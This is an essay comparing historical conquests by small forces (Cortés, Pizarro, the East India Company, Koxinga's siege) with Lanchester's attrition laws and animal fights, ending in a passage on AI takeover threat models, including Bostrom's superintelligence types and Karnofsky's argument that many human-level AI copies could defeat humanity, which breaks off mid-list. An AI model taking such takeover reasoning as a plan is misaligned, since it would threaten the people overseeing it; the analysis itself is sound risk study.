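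The caveat fits Peru particularly well. Kokotajlo accepts that the epidemic there helped start the civil war, but he thinks Pizarro would have done as well against a smaller population that had fought such a war for some other reason. That argument still makes the war important, and a civil war is a time of chaos and disruption. Albuquerque's success shows that a small force can take cities without an epidemic. It is weaker evidence about whether Pizarro could have taken an empire without one, because Albuquerque never tried to take an empire.

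### Local aims and Spanish rule

Cortés claimed that he had devised the alliance with Tlaxcala. Restall thinks this ignores the Tlaxcalans' own aim of defeating Tenochtitlan. They had first tested the Spaniards in battle and could see what steel and horses would add to their own army. Historians have struggled to explain why the expedition, on its way to Tenochtitlan in 1519, made a detour to the city of Cholula and massacred its lords. Cortés told the king that he was preventing treachery. According to a review on the website Not Even Past, Restall argues in a later book that Tlaxcala's leaders planned the massacre to punish Cholula for deserting their alliance and joining the Aztecs.

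Publishers Weekly summarizes the view of the conquest in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* as "in many respects a civil war between natives". That describes the fighting well, but the winners of a civil war usually take power, and here Spain took it instead of its native allies. The Spaniards also fought one another in both Mexico and Peru, and Kokotajlo asks why no ambitious local ruler used those quarrels to divide and defeat them.

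Part of the explanation, according to Carballo, is that Mesoamerican empires usually taxed a defeated city but left its government, religion and economy alone. The Tlaxcalans expected something similar from a Spanish victory, and had no reason to think they were helping to found a state that would try to control its subjects directly. By the time the difference became clear, Tenochtitlan was in ruins and no other local power was strong enough to replace it.

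In a talk published as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo explains how the allies came together by describing conquest as a process of persuading people to obey. Each victory brings in allies, who help to win the next one. A city deciding whom to support also has to guess whom its neighbours will support, so a leader gains followers simply because everyone expects him to win. The Spaniards also benefited from being outsiders. Two cities with a long history of war might each work with Cortés more readily than with each other, which put the Spaniards at the centre of the alliance even though they made up 1% of its army.

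The Spaniards still did not control most of what they claimed. Restall notes in another passage of his book, reproduced in Far Outliers' *Spanish Conquest Never Complete* (2012), that most native people under Spanish rule kept living in their own towns for centuries, speaking their own languages and answering to their own elders. The settlers were mostly artisans and professionals who depended on local farmers for food, so they had good reason to leave native communities intact. Tlaxcala kept partial self-government through the sixteenth century, and its soldiers fought for Spain from Central America to what is now the south-western United States. Some Maya states stayed independent into the early twentieth century.

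In reply to a reader who made a similar point, Kokotajlo wrote that the important date is when the invaded people lose any realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if the worst consequences come much later. This is a sensible way to date a conquest, but it makes Pizarro's look slower. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, besieged fewer than 200 of them in Cusco, and his forces destroyed four Spanish relief columns. The defenders held out with the help of thousands of Andean allies, and Manco withdrew to the mountains, where his successors ruled until 1572.

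## Where European conquest failed and how technology spread

Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque are famous because they won. Studying only them risks a selection effect, in which conclusions are skewed because the cases were chosen for their success. Suppose 40 captains each set out with a 10% chance of conquest. About four would succeed, and a reader who knew only about those four would think such expeditions usually worked. The reader might also credit the winners' horses, steel and nerve, even though the captains who failed had them too.

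Hernando de Soto was one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca. In 1539 he landed in Florida with more than 600 men and over 200 horses, a stronger force than Pizarro's or the one Cortés first brought to Mexico. He took chiefs hostage, as he had seen Pizarro do, but in 1540 one of them, Tascalusa, led him into an ambush. De Soto died of fever in 1542, and about half his men reached Mexico the next year, having conquered nothing. The peoples they met had no imperial capital to seize and no single war of succession to join. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés in 1520, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men. Four of them reached Mexico eight years later.

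### Defeats in Chile and Africa

Spain's longest failure in the Americas was against the Mapuche of southern Chile. Pedro de Valdivia founded Santiago in 1541 and then built forts and towns in Mapuche country. Lautaro, a young Mapuche who had worked as Valdivia's groom, escaped and taught his people what he had learned about horses. In December 1553 he sent one fresh group of warriors after another against Valdivia at Tucapel until the Spanish horses were exhausted. Valdivia and the 40 or 50 Spaniards with him died.

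Within a generation the Mapuche had their own cavalry. In 1598 they killed another governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, who had captured the last independent Inca ruler 26 years earlier. By 1604 the Spaniards had lost all seven of their towns south of the Biobío River. Spain had to keep a paid army of up to 2,000 men on the frontier, and most of the region stayed independent until Chile occupied it in the 1880s.

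Epidemics hit the Mapuche too, so disease did not guarantee a Spanish victory. The Mapuche followed many local leaders, none of whom could surrender on behalf of the rest. They also had decades to learn from the Spaniards, while the Aztecs had barely two years. Spain might have won a bigger war, but southern Chile's modest wealth gave it less reason to pay for one.

The Portuguese lost in Africa while Albuquerque was winning in India. In March 1510, Francisco de Almeida, his predecessor as governor, stopped at Table Bay, near the Cape of Good Hope, on his way home. About 150 of his men went ashore to raid the Khoikhoi, local herders who fought with spears and stones and used their cattle as moving cover. The Khoikhoi killed Almeida and more than 60 others.

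In 1578 King Sebastian of Portugal invaded Morocco with about 17,000 men. The Moroccan army was much larger and had cannon and thousands of handguns. Sebastian died at Alcácer Quibir, and almost all his men died or were captured. He left no heir, and two years later the king of Spain took over Portugal. Sebastian's army had no large technological lead over the Moroccans and too few men to win without one.

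### Sharman's argument

The political scientist Jason Sharman thinks such failures were typical. He doubts that Europeans had much military superiority overseas before the late eighteenth century, and his book *Empires of the Weak* (2019) argues that outside the Americas they usually survived because powerful rulers tolerated them. His *Myths of military revolution* argues that before industrialisation, Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to stronger states. They rarely used the large armies and massed musket fire that had changed war in Europe. StrategyPage's review of *Empires of the Weak* notes that outside the Americas they mostly held small coastal footholds.

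The East India Company, the English trading company that later ruled India, went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686 and lost. In 1690 its envoys had to beg the emperor Aurangzeb's pardon and pay a fine of 150,000 rupees. The Japanese government confined Dutch traders to a small artificial island at Nagasaki for more than two centuries.

Europeans did usually win at sea. Sharman, in *Gunboat Diplomacy*, attributes this to heavier cannon, sturdier hulls and rigging that let ships sail closer to the wind. But he thinks Europeans gained control of Asian waters largely because the great Asian empires took little interest in controlling them. In the early fifteenth century China had sent fleets with up to 26,000 men as far as East Africa, and in the 1590s Japan shipped well over 100,000 soldiers to Korea. No European state could move so many people overseas until the nineteenth century. The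 Mughals found it cheaper to bribe Europeans than to build a navy against them.

The Portuguese used their strength at sea to run a protection racket, selling passes to merchant ships and attacking those without them. They were much less dangerous on land. A ruler in Sri Lanka said the Christians could be lords of the sea while he was lord of the land. European states did field large professional armies against the Ottoman Empire, but Times Higher Education's review of *Empires of the Weak* reports that they lost more often than they won. That record depends on the period, since Austria had driven the Ottomans out of most of Hungary by 1699.

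The best reply to Sharman is that Europeans were weak on land, as he says, but their few advantages still mattered a great deal. Ships and forts let a small force choose its battles, hold a harbour against a large army and wait for help. European companies and governments were also good at borrowing and raising revenue, so they could keep paying for a war after losing battles. Taiwan is a good case for testing the point about ships and forts, and India for testing the point about money.

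### The siege of Taiwan

The Dutch East India Company ruled part of Taiwan from Fort Zeelandia, on the south-west coast. In April 1661 the Chinese warlord Koxinga (Zheng Chenggong) arrived with about 250 vessels and at least 20,000 experienced soldiers. He was losing a war against China's new Qing dynasty and needed a base. He believed the Dutch had fewer than a thousand men in the fort.

The historian Tonio Andrade once thought that Koxinga had won easily, as Sharman's argument would suggest, but Dutch and Chinese records changed his mind, as he explains in *An Accelerating Divergence?* (2011). Dutch muskets and drill gave no advantage. When 240 musketeers landed to attack a larger Chinese force, they fired three volleys, but the Chinese kept formation, replied with arrows and surrounded them. The Dutch panicked, and many died. Dutch cannon were no better than Koxinga's, and his gunners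 were probably more skilful.

The Dutch were clearly ahead only in ships and forts. A typical Chinese war junk carried eight to ten cannon, while a Dutch warship could carry 30 or more. In 1663, after Koxinga's death, his family's commanders had more than 100 ships against 15 Dutch ones, yet wrote to the Dutch admiral, "We cannot with our ships fight against your ships." Fort Zeelandia had bastions jutting from its corners, so the defenders could fire on attackers from several sides at once. Chinese city walls were much thicker but did not allow such crossfire.

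On 25 May, Koxinga's men gathered in the open before a possible assault, and the fort's guns killed or wounded as many as 1,800 of them. Koxinga then blockaded the fort. He had timed the invasion so that the monsoon winds would stop the Dutch from sending for help, but a small yacht reached Java by way of the Philippines, and a relief fleet arrived in August. By then hunger and disease had disabled up to half of Koxinga's army.

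Chinese defectors advised the Dutch to use the new ships to cut off Koxinga's rice supply. The Dutch attacked his guns instead, in water too shallow for their ships, and lost five vessels and 128 men. Andrade thinks they might have won the war with a better strategy. A new supply of rice saved Koxinga's army, and the fort surrendered in February 1662, nine months after the siege began.

In December a German sergeant, Hans Radij, defected from the fort after a night's drinking. Historians have often credited him with showing Koxinga its weak point, a small outlying fort on a hill. Andrade's *Did Zheng Chenggong Need a Drunk German’s Help...?* (2008) finds that Koxinga had known about the hill since May. Koxinga had also learned from his mistakes in May, when his gunners had no cover, and by September they were firing from well-protected positions. Andrade's 2011 article gives Radij more credit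 for the final siegeworks, so it is unclear how much Koxinga still needed to learn from a European.

The siege supports both sides of the argument. A fort and a few ships held off an army about 20 times as large for nine months, a greater advantage than one would expect from Sharman's account. But the Dutch still lost once an Asian power committed a full army against them. The same had happened in 1624, when the Ming dynasty sent about 10,000 troops and a war fleet against their fort on the Pescadores, islands between China and Taiwan, and forced them to leave. The Dutch then moved to Taiwan, where no Chinese dynasty tried to drive them out before the siege.

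### Why most of Africa stayed closed

Europeans traded along the African coast for four centuries before they conquered much of the interior. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick credits steam engines, medicine and better guns with changing this. In his later book *Power over Peoples*, he describes the three as "necessary but not sufficient" for Western success, in a passage quoted by the historical journal *Connections*.

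Malaria was the worst obstacle. In the 1820s and 1830s nearly half the British soldiers stationed in Sierra Leone died each year, mostly of fever. When the shipbuilder Macgregor Laird took two steamers up the Niger in 1832, only nine of the 48 Europeans on board came home. In 1854 the steamer *Pleiad* travelled 700 miles up the Niger and another 250 up the Benue. Its commander, William Baikie, had the crew take quinine, a drug made from the bark of a South American tree, to prevent malaria. All twelve Europeans and all 54 Africans on board survived, according to Far Outliers' *Quinine’s Role in Exploring Africa* (2019). The *Pleiad* spent less time on the river than Laird's ships had, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

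Steam power let European ships go upriver against wind and current. Sharman agrees that before steam, they lost much of their advantage near the shore and in rivers. *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of an earlier article by Headrick, says that river steamboats opened up large parts of China as well as Africa.

Guns changed last. In 1850 many African armies had much the same muskets as European armies, because Europeans had been selling muskets to Africans for generations. A soldier had to load a musket from the muzzle, usually standing up, and could fire two or three times a minute. In the 1860s rifles that loaded from the back, which soldiers could reload lying down, became common in European armies. Repeating rifles and the Maxim machine gun followed in the 1880s. Europeans controlled about a tenth of Africa in the 1870s and about nine tenths by 1914.

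The order of events fits Headrick's explanation. The main early exceptions, French Algeria and the settler colonies of South Africa, were also in regions with less malaria. But quinine may not have been strictly necessary. In 1895 a French army invaded Madagascar without using the drug properly. It lost about 25 men in combat and more than 5,000 to disease, but still conquered the island. Quinine made conquest much less deadly for European armies, which made governments more willing to attempt it.

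Ethiopia kept its independence by getting the same guns as the Europeans. Emperor Menelik II bought rifles and cannon from France, Russia and Italy, which were competing for influence there. In 1890 European governments had agreed to restrict sales of modern rifles across most of tropical Africa, but their rivalry kept Menelik supplied. On 1 March 1896, at Adwa, about 17,700 men under Italian command, some 7,000 of them Eritreans, attacked an Ethiopian army of around 100,000, most of whom had firearms. The Italian brigades lost touch with one another during a night march, partly because of a bad map, and the Ethiopians defeated them separately. About 6,000 of the invaders died and at least 3,000 became prisoners. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

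Menelik's numbers would have mattered much less without the rifles. He also needed a state that could collect taxes to pay for them and bring rival nobles' armies to the same battlefield. Even so, his army was running out of food and might have had to leave within days if the Italians had waited.

### Muskets in New Zealand and horses on the plains

New Zealand's Musket Wars show the effect of technology more clearly, because everyone involved was Maori. The tribes shared a language and customs, and there is no reason to think they differed in ability, but some got guns sooner than others. The Ngapuhi lived around the Bay of Islands, in the far north, where whaling and trading ships often stopped.

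A few muskets did not help the Ngapuhi much. In about 1807 another northern tribe, the Ngati Whatua, ambushed a Ngapuhi force that had some guns and defeated it with clubs and spears. The Ngapuhi leader Hongi Hika later visited England, where King George IV gave him presents. He exchanged most of them in Sydney for several hundred muskets. In 1821 he led about 2,000 men south, perhaps half of them with guns, against tribes that had almost none. Over the next few years he won a series of one-sided victories.

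The tribes he attacked had good reason to buy muskets, and traders were willing to sell to anyone. Maori prepared flax for the traders, sometimes a ton of it for a single gun. They also dug trenches into their hill forts to protect themselves from bullets. By the early 1830s most tribes had muskets, and Ngapuhi raids no longer brought easy victories. The wars may have killed about 20,000 people out of a population of around 100,000, though estimates vary widely. Old quarrels also helped cause the fighting, and the potato, a newly introduced crop, fed longer campaigns. But neither explains why the Ngapuhi were so successful for about ten years and not afterwards.

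Horses and guns reached the North American plains from opposite directions. Horses spread north from Spanish New Mexico, where the law forbade selling guns to Native Americans. French and British fur traders sold guns in the north-east, where there were few horses. The Comanche and their relatives the Shoshone gained power from early access to horses, and the Shoshone used them to raid the Blackfoot farther north. An old man named Saukamappee told the fur trader David Thompson that in about the 1730s, the Blackfoot and their allies brought ten guns to a battle with the Shoshone. The Shoshone had never faced guns, and their line broke. The Blackfoot soon had horses as well, and by the end of the century they had driven the Shoshone off much of the northern plains.

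### Meiji Japan

Copying a modern navy is harder than buying a musket. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived near Tokyo with four warships, two of them steamers, and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan had no ships that could stop him. In 1868 reformers overthrew the Tokugawa shogunate in the name of the emperor Meiji. They abolished the lords' private domains, introduced a national land tax and conscripted an army. French and then German officers trained the army, British officers trained the navy, and the government sent students abroad so that they could learn to replace the foreign officers.

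China was also buying modern weapons. The Ming dynasty had already set up an office in the sixteenth century to study and produce Portuguese guns. Andrade argues in *Ways of War* that China kept up with the West in military technology until well into the eighteenth century. When China fought Japan in 1894, its northern fleet had two German-built battleships larger than any ship in the Japanese navy.

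Japan defeated China in the war of 1894–95. A Reed College article on Andrade's research says that Japan outmanoeuvred and outfought China without a lead in military technology. The Qing government collected little revenue for a country of China's size. Its fleets belonged to separate regions, and the southern ones mostly stayed out of the war. Both countries had imported weapons, but only Japan had rebuilt its government to use them. Japan also defeated Russia in 1905, little more than fifty years after Perry's visit.

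### What decided how long a lead lasted

| Lead | How rivals caught up | Roughly how long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch fort against Koxinga | Studied it and built better siegeworks | 9 months |
| Ngapuhi muskets | Bought muskets from traders | 10 to 15 years |
| Spanish horses in Chile | Captured horses and bred them | 20 to 40 years |
| Western steamships and guns against Japan | Bought them, hired teachers and rebuilt the state | 50 years |

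These leads lasted longest where the weaker side had to change the most to catch up. Horses breed, so a few captured animals can start a herd. Musket users need a supplier of guns and powder, so a lead in muskets depends on who controls that trade. A steam navy also requires dockyards, engineers and a government that can pay for them year after year.

A lead also lasts longer if the side that holds it keeps improving. European guns kept getting better, for reasons Hoffman models in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, so a ruler who caught up with one generation of weapons could soon be behind again. Copying helps only people who survive long enough to do it. The Mapuche had time to breed horses even if they lost many battles, but Tenochtitlan fell before the Aztecs could do anything similar. A short lead can therefore have permanent effects if the leading side uses it to take land, revenue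 or allies.

### British rule through Indian soldiers

The East India Company turned small victories into an empire by hiring Indian soldiers, known as sepoys, and paying them with Indian taxes. In 1757 its commander Robert Clive led about 3,000 men against some 50,000 under Siraj ud-Daulah, the ruler of Bengal, at Plassey. But Bengal's leading bankers had joined a plot against Siraj, and one of his generals, Mir Jafar, kept a large part of the army out of the battle. The Company made Mir Jafar ruler in return. It won a harder battle at Buxar in 1764, and the next year the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, which had more than 20 million people.

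Most of the soldiers on the British side were Indian throughout:

| British side | Europeans | Indians | European share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plassey, 1757 | About 900 | About 2,100 | 30% |
| Buxar, 1764 | 857 | 6,215 | 12% |
| All forces in India, 1857 | About 45,000 | About 230,000 | 16% |

Bengal's taxes allowed the East India Company to pay soldiers more regularly than many Indian rulers could. Regular pay attracted recruits, and a larger army could conquer more land to tax. Indian bankers lent money against the expected revenue, so the Company could keep fighting before the taxes came in. Some Indian princes also paid for the upkeep of Company troops stationed in their territory.

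The Company's lead in weapons did not last. Mysore, in southern India, trained infantry in the European style and used iron-cased rockets. In 1780 its army destroyed a Company force of about 3,800 at Pollilur. The Company replaced its losses with money and soldiers from Bengal, some of whom came by sea. By the 1790s it had more revenue than any other Indian power, and in 1799 it killed Mysore's ruler, Tipu Sultan, and took much of the kingdom. Tipu had tried to build a navy but could not threaten the Company's supply lines at sea.

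India supports Sharman's view that Europeans needed local partners, since the Company could not have fought without Indian soldiers and bankers. But the Company was not subordinate to them. Its tax revenue, its credit and a chain of command that outlasted any one governor let it set the terms of these partnerships, much as Cortés had gained power from his position at the centre of an alliance.

The arrangement depended on the sepoys not acting together against their employer. In 1857 most of the Company's Bengal army mutinied, but its Madras army and nearly all of its Bombay army stayed loyal, and Sikhs and Gurkhas helped the British retake Delhi. If all 230,000 Indian soldiers had rebelled, they would have outnumbered the British troops in India by five to one. The British government took over from the Company in 1858. By the mid-1860s it had raised the ratio to about one British soldier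 for every two Indian soldiers, and it kept nearly all the artillery in British hands.

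## How fighting quality trades against numbers

After the mutiny of 1857, Britain had fewer British soldiers than Indian recruits in India and relied on better weapons to make up the difference. How much better a smaller force must be to match a larger one depends on how the two sides fight. In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester calculated this for two simple kinds of battle.

### Lanchester's two laws

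Suppose that two armies with guns meet in the open, where everyone can aim at everyone else. Let m and n be the numbers still fighting on each side. Let a be the rate at which each of the m fighters kills opponents, and b the rate for each of the n fighters. These rates are what "quality" means here. Each side loses people at a rate equal to the number of its opponents times their quality:

dm/dt = −bn and dn/dt = −am

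Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves am dm = bn dn. Adding up the losses since the start, when the numbers were m₀ and n₀, gives

a(m₀² − m²) = b(n₀² − n²)

The m side wins if it still has fighters when n reaches zero, which requires am₀² to exceed bn₀². An army's strength is therefore its quality times the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger army fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more people. If 300 soldiers fight 100 of equal quality to the end, the larger army loses only 17.

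In a narrow pass, fighters may have to meet one against one, with the rest waiting behind to replace anyone who falls. If d duels are under way, then

dm/dt = −bd and dn/dt = −ad

Dividing one equation by the other removes both d and time, giving a(m₀ − m) = b(n₀ − n), so strength is quality times numbers. The 300 soldiers would now lose 100 people in killing the other 100. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, credit the equations for duels to the biologists Franks and Partridge. Lanchester's own equations for this "linear law" lead to the same result but make losses proportional to m times n, which suits blind fire into an area, where shots hit less often as the enemy thins out.

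A side outnumbered 3 to 1 needs 9 times the enemy's quality to break even under the square law and 3 times under the linear law. Under the square law, small differences in quality near that point have large effects. If 100 fighters face 300 and are 8 times as good, they all die and leave 100 enemies alive. If they are 10 times as good, they win with about 32 survivors.

A side outnumbered 100 to 1 needs fighters 10,000 times as good in the open and 100 times as good in a series of duels. It needs less of an advantage in the open if it fights the enemy one part at a time. If 100 fighters meet 10,000 opponents in 100 successive groups of 100, being 100 times as good is enough even under the square law. The shah of Khwarazm gave Genghis Khan this kind of opportunity by dividing his army among his cities.

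### What the equations leave out

In Lanchester's equations, higher quality, such as a better gun, protects fighters only by letting them kill enemies sooner. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons point out that in hand-to-hand fighting, a strong or skilful animal is also harder to kill. If quality improves defence as much as attack, a side outnumbered 3 to 1 in a series of duels needs only about 1.7 times the quality (the square root of 3) to be evenly matched.

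Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons also consider crowding. Two attackers may kill an opponent much faster than one, but a tenth attacker adds little. The "crowding" figures below assume that fighters reach half their maximum killing rate when they outnumber the enemy three to one.

| Kind of fight | Quality needed at 3 to 1 | Quality needed at 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can attack everyone (square law) | 9 | 10,000 |
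| The same, with crowding | 5 | 292 |
| One against one (linear law) | 3 | 100 |
| One against one, where quality also protects | 1.7 | 10 |

The simple models also assume that all fighters on a side are of equal quality, that all of them take part in the battle, that no reinforcements arrive, and that both sides fight to the death. Real wars break these assumptions. Cortés received reinforcements by sea, the Aztec army at Otumba broke up when its leader died, and much of the Bengali army at Plassey never fought.

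Unsurprisingly, then, the square law has a poor record. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons report that data from human warfare generally do not support it, even where soldiers could concentrate their fire. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) adds that nobody has found empirical support for the familiar rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. Some military analysts compromise by raising numbers to the power of 1.5, so a side outnumbered 3 to 1 would need 5.2 times the quality to match its enemy, and a side outnumbered 100 to 1 would need 1,000 times. The laws are more useful for showing why the kind of fight matters than for predicting who will win a battle.

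### Ants on open and broken ground

Ants suit these models better than soldiers do, because workers fight to the death in large numbers. Biologists have used the square law to explain why army ants attack in huge swarms of workers smaller than their prey. The University of Hong Kong's *Ant societies developed by exchanging personal protection for shared strength* describes research from December 2025 which found that some other species have similarly evolved to put less armour on each worker and produce more workers.

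*Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* (Lymbery, Webber and Didham, 2023) tested whether terrain changes the value of numbers, first in the video game *Age of Empires II*. On open ground, nine strong Teutonic Knights could defeat up to 50 weaker Two-Handed Swordsmen. When barriers of water forced the swordsmen through narrow gaps, the knights could defeat up to 70.

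The researchers then put 20 Australian meat ants, each about 8 millimetres long, against 5 to 200 Argentine ants, each about 2 millimetres long. Some battles took place in bare plastic containers and others in containers with wooden strips glued to the floor to form lanes. More meat ants died as the number of opponents rose, but fewer died in the lanes than in the open.

Professional Pest Manager's *Ant Battles* reports, however, that all the Argentine ants died in every battle, even when they outnumbered the meat ants 10 to 1. Terrain affected how many meat ants died but not which side won. If the square law held in the open containers, a meat ant's fighting quality must have been more than 100 times an Argentine ant's; if the linear law held, more than 10 times. The experiment supports the prediction about terrain but doesn't show which figure is right. In an earlier experiment, Plowes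 and Adams (2005) found that deaths in battles between fire ants did not follow the square law.

Outside the laboratory, Argentine ants live in enormous colonies and often displace larger native species, especially where people have cleared the ground. Lymbery and colleagues suggest that putting natural debris back could help the native ants. Clearing land also harms native ants in other ways, so the pattern alone does not show that open ground helps the invaders win fights.

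### When chimpanzees attack

Chimpanzees seem to judge the odds before they fight. In one experiment, researchers played the call of an unfamiliar male to groups of wild chimpanzees, and only groups with at least three adult males approached. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, a review of such work, concludes that chimpanzees choose to fight when they outnumber their rivals by about 1.5 to 1. Under the square law, this advantage would make them 2.25 times as strong. When they kill, they usually outnumber the victim by far more, with a median of about eight attackers to one victim. They also use hills to detect rivals from a distance, according to *Chimpanzees make tactical use of high elevation in territorial contexts* (2023).

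This caution is evidence that numbers matter to chimpanzees, but it is not good evidence for the square law, because an animal should prefer to outnumber its enemy under the linear law too.

A recent conflict among chimpanzees in Uganda shows that the larger community does not always have the advantage. The Ngogo chimpanzees lived as one community for the first two decades of research, according to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026). They began to divide in 2015 and had permanently separated into Western and Central groups by 2018. The University of Arizona's *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence* (2026) reports at least 24 deaths, including seven adult males.

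The Western group of chimpanzees carried out all the lethal raids that researchers observed, even though it was the smaller group. ScienceBlog's *Chimpanzee Civil War Rewrites What We Know About Violence* reports that it was outnumbered roughly three to one, and that the researchers attribute its success to its close social bonds. Cohesion can let a smaller group outnumber its opponents in individual encounters. If ten Western males travel together and catch one Central male alone, they outnumber him ten to one, however many allies he has elsewhere.

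### Which states win wars

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Ivan Arreguin-Toft studied 200 wars fought since 1800 between sides of very unequal power. He measured power by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's score because great powers have commitments elsewhere. He included a war if the stronger side's score was still at least five times the weaker side's. A state with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its enemy would just qualify, so these wars were less lopsided than "five to one" suggests.

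The stronger side won 71.5% of them, but its success rate fell over time:

| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

Arreguin-Toft attributes the defeats mainly to strategy. A strong army does well against an enemy that fights the same way, but may struggle when, for example, it seeks open battle and the enemy turns to guerrilla warfare. According to a summary of his work by the French Ministry of Defence (2013), the stronger side won 76.8% of 151 wars in which both sides used the same approach, and 36.4% of 22 wars in which they used opposite ones.

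Eight wins in 22 wars is a small sample, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 57%, although even 57% is well below 76.8%. Researchers also had to classify each side's strategy after they knew who had won. A strong state can lose such a war with its army intact, by deciding that the prize is no longer worth fighting for. Strategy may not explain the whole decline, because modern weapons also became easier for weak states to get and nationalism made conquered people harder to rule.

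Biddle (2006) writes in *Military Power* that standard measures of military capability are "no better than coin flips" at predicting results. This is compatible with Arreguin-Toft's 71.5%, because numbers should predict better when one side greatly outnumbers the other. Before the 1991 Gulf War, even the closest forecast of American casualties was more than twice the actual number, and most were more than ten times too high.

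Biddle thinks the missing factor is how armies use their forces. By 1914 modern firepower had made it suicidal to advance in a mass across open ground. By 1918 successful armies had learned to spread out, use cover, move in small independent units and suppress the enemy with supporting fire. An army that cannot do this loses its soldiers before it can benefit from their numbers. In March 1918 the Germans broke through in conditions that should have favoured the defence. A British armoured attack in Normandy failed in July 1944, although conditions should have favoured the attacker. Biddle chose these two battles because theories based on weapons and numbers should have predicted their outcomes easily.

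Biddle's theory does not cover guerrilla wars or fighting at sea. He also acknowledges a selection effect, because states that expect to lose may give in without fighting, as the weaker ruler sometimes does in Hoffman's model. The wars that do happen may therefore be the ones whose results were hardest to predict, and statistics on them could understate how much power numbers and wealth bring in peacetime.

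### Output per head

In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argues that totals such as GDP, a country's total yearly output, make large, poor countries look too powerful, because these countries use much of their output to feed, police and govern their own people. He instead multiplies GDP by GDP per head, which stands in for military efficiency, according to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of his book. He finds that this measure predicts the results of great powers' wars and disputes over the past 200 years better than totals do.

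Beckley's measure, GDP times GDP per head, equals population times the square of output per head. Lanchester's square law does the reverse, squaring numbers rather than quality. A country of 30 million people producing $20,000 each has a smaller GDP than a country of 100 million producing $10,000 each, but it scores 20% higher on Beckley's measure. A country outnumbered 100 to 1 would need only 10 times the output per head to match its rival's score.

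The measure has exceptions. When Japan defeated China in 1895, China had nearly ten times as many people, and Japan's output per head was perhaps twice China's. China would have been more than twice as strong by the formula. North Vietnam is another exception, since it was far poorer than the United States. Economists have had to reconstruct nineteenth-century GDP from incomplete records, which is one reason Arreguin-Toft used people and soldiers instead.

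Even where the measure works, it does not show what rich countries do better. Biddle and Long, in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (2004), attribute democracies' success in war largely to skilled and educated people, good relations between soldiers and civilian leaders, and Western cultural background. Beckley gives more credit to economic development. The two explanations are hard to separate, since rich countries can afford more schools. The economic historian Mark Harrison found that in the two world wars, leadership, organisation and morale depended largely on wealth, geography and time. A rich country that survived the first attacks could usually fix its other weaknesses. The Soviet Union was an exception in the Second World War, because its command economy produced far more military power than expected for its wealth.

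### Fighting quality and intelligence

None of this research measured inborn intelligence. In Lanchester's equations, quality is only the rate at which a fighter kills, which can come from a longer sword, a good meal or years of drill. Meat ants had the advantage in quality because they were bigger. Output per head reflects machines, schools and laws, and the states that fought these wars were all human. A rich country's victory over a poor one is therefore no evidence of a cognitive advantage.

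The equations show how large any such advantage would have to be. Being twice as clever does not make someone twice as deadly, and nobody has established how one translates into the other. If intelligence worked only by making each fighter better, a group outnumbered 100 to 1 in the open would need an enormous advantage per fighter to win.

Intelligence might help more by changing the kind of fight. A commander outnumbered 100 to 1 who draws the enemy into a narrow pass, or catches it in small groups, can cut the advantage in quality each soldier needs from 10,000 times to 100 times. But commanders can learn such methods from others, and the methods work only if the troops can carry them out. The armies of 1918 fought far more effectively than those of 1914 because they had learned new methods over four years of war, though their soldiers' inborn abilities had not changed.

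## AI systems that outnumber people

A company that has trained one capable AI system can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. It doesn't have to feed or school them, and a new copy can start work within seconds. Adding copies is therefore far easier than recruiting soldiers was for Genghis Khan or the East India Company. Some people who study AI risk fear that such copies could defeat humanity even if none of them were smarter than a person.

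### Collective, speed and quality superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three ways a system could vastly exceed human ability. A collective superintelligence has an advantage in numbers and coordination. It consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any mind or group that exists today. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A quality superintelligence has a cognitive advantage. It is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, so it can solve problems that no number of people could, just as no number of chimpanzees could do algebra.

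A fast AI system can do the work of many people. One that thinks 50 times as fast as a person and works all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as many as someone on a 40-hour week, does as much thinking as 210 full-time workers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at that speed on 6% of its computing power. Even if each copy were no cleverer than a person, together they would do as much thinking as 210 million full-time workers.

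Speed and numbers are only roughly interchangeable. One fast system does better when each step depends on the one before, while a crowd of slower workers does better at jobs that need attention in many places at once, such as answering thousands of customers. Neither can speed up a physical process such as the growth of a crop.

### Karnofsky's estimate

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems would not need superhuman intelligence to defeat humanity, by which he means being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He leaves aside why they would try, and asks whether they would succeed if people kept building systems with human-like skills and those systems coordinated to overthrow humanity. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on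 another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

His argument has three steps:

1. Training an AI system takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Whoever trains the first human-level system can therefore run a vast number of copies straight away.
2. The copies earn money, which pays for more hardware, and do research on running more copies on the same chips. Their number could quickly reach billions.
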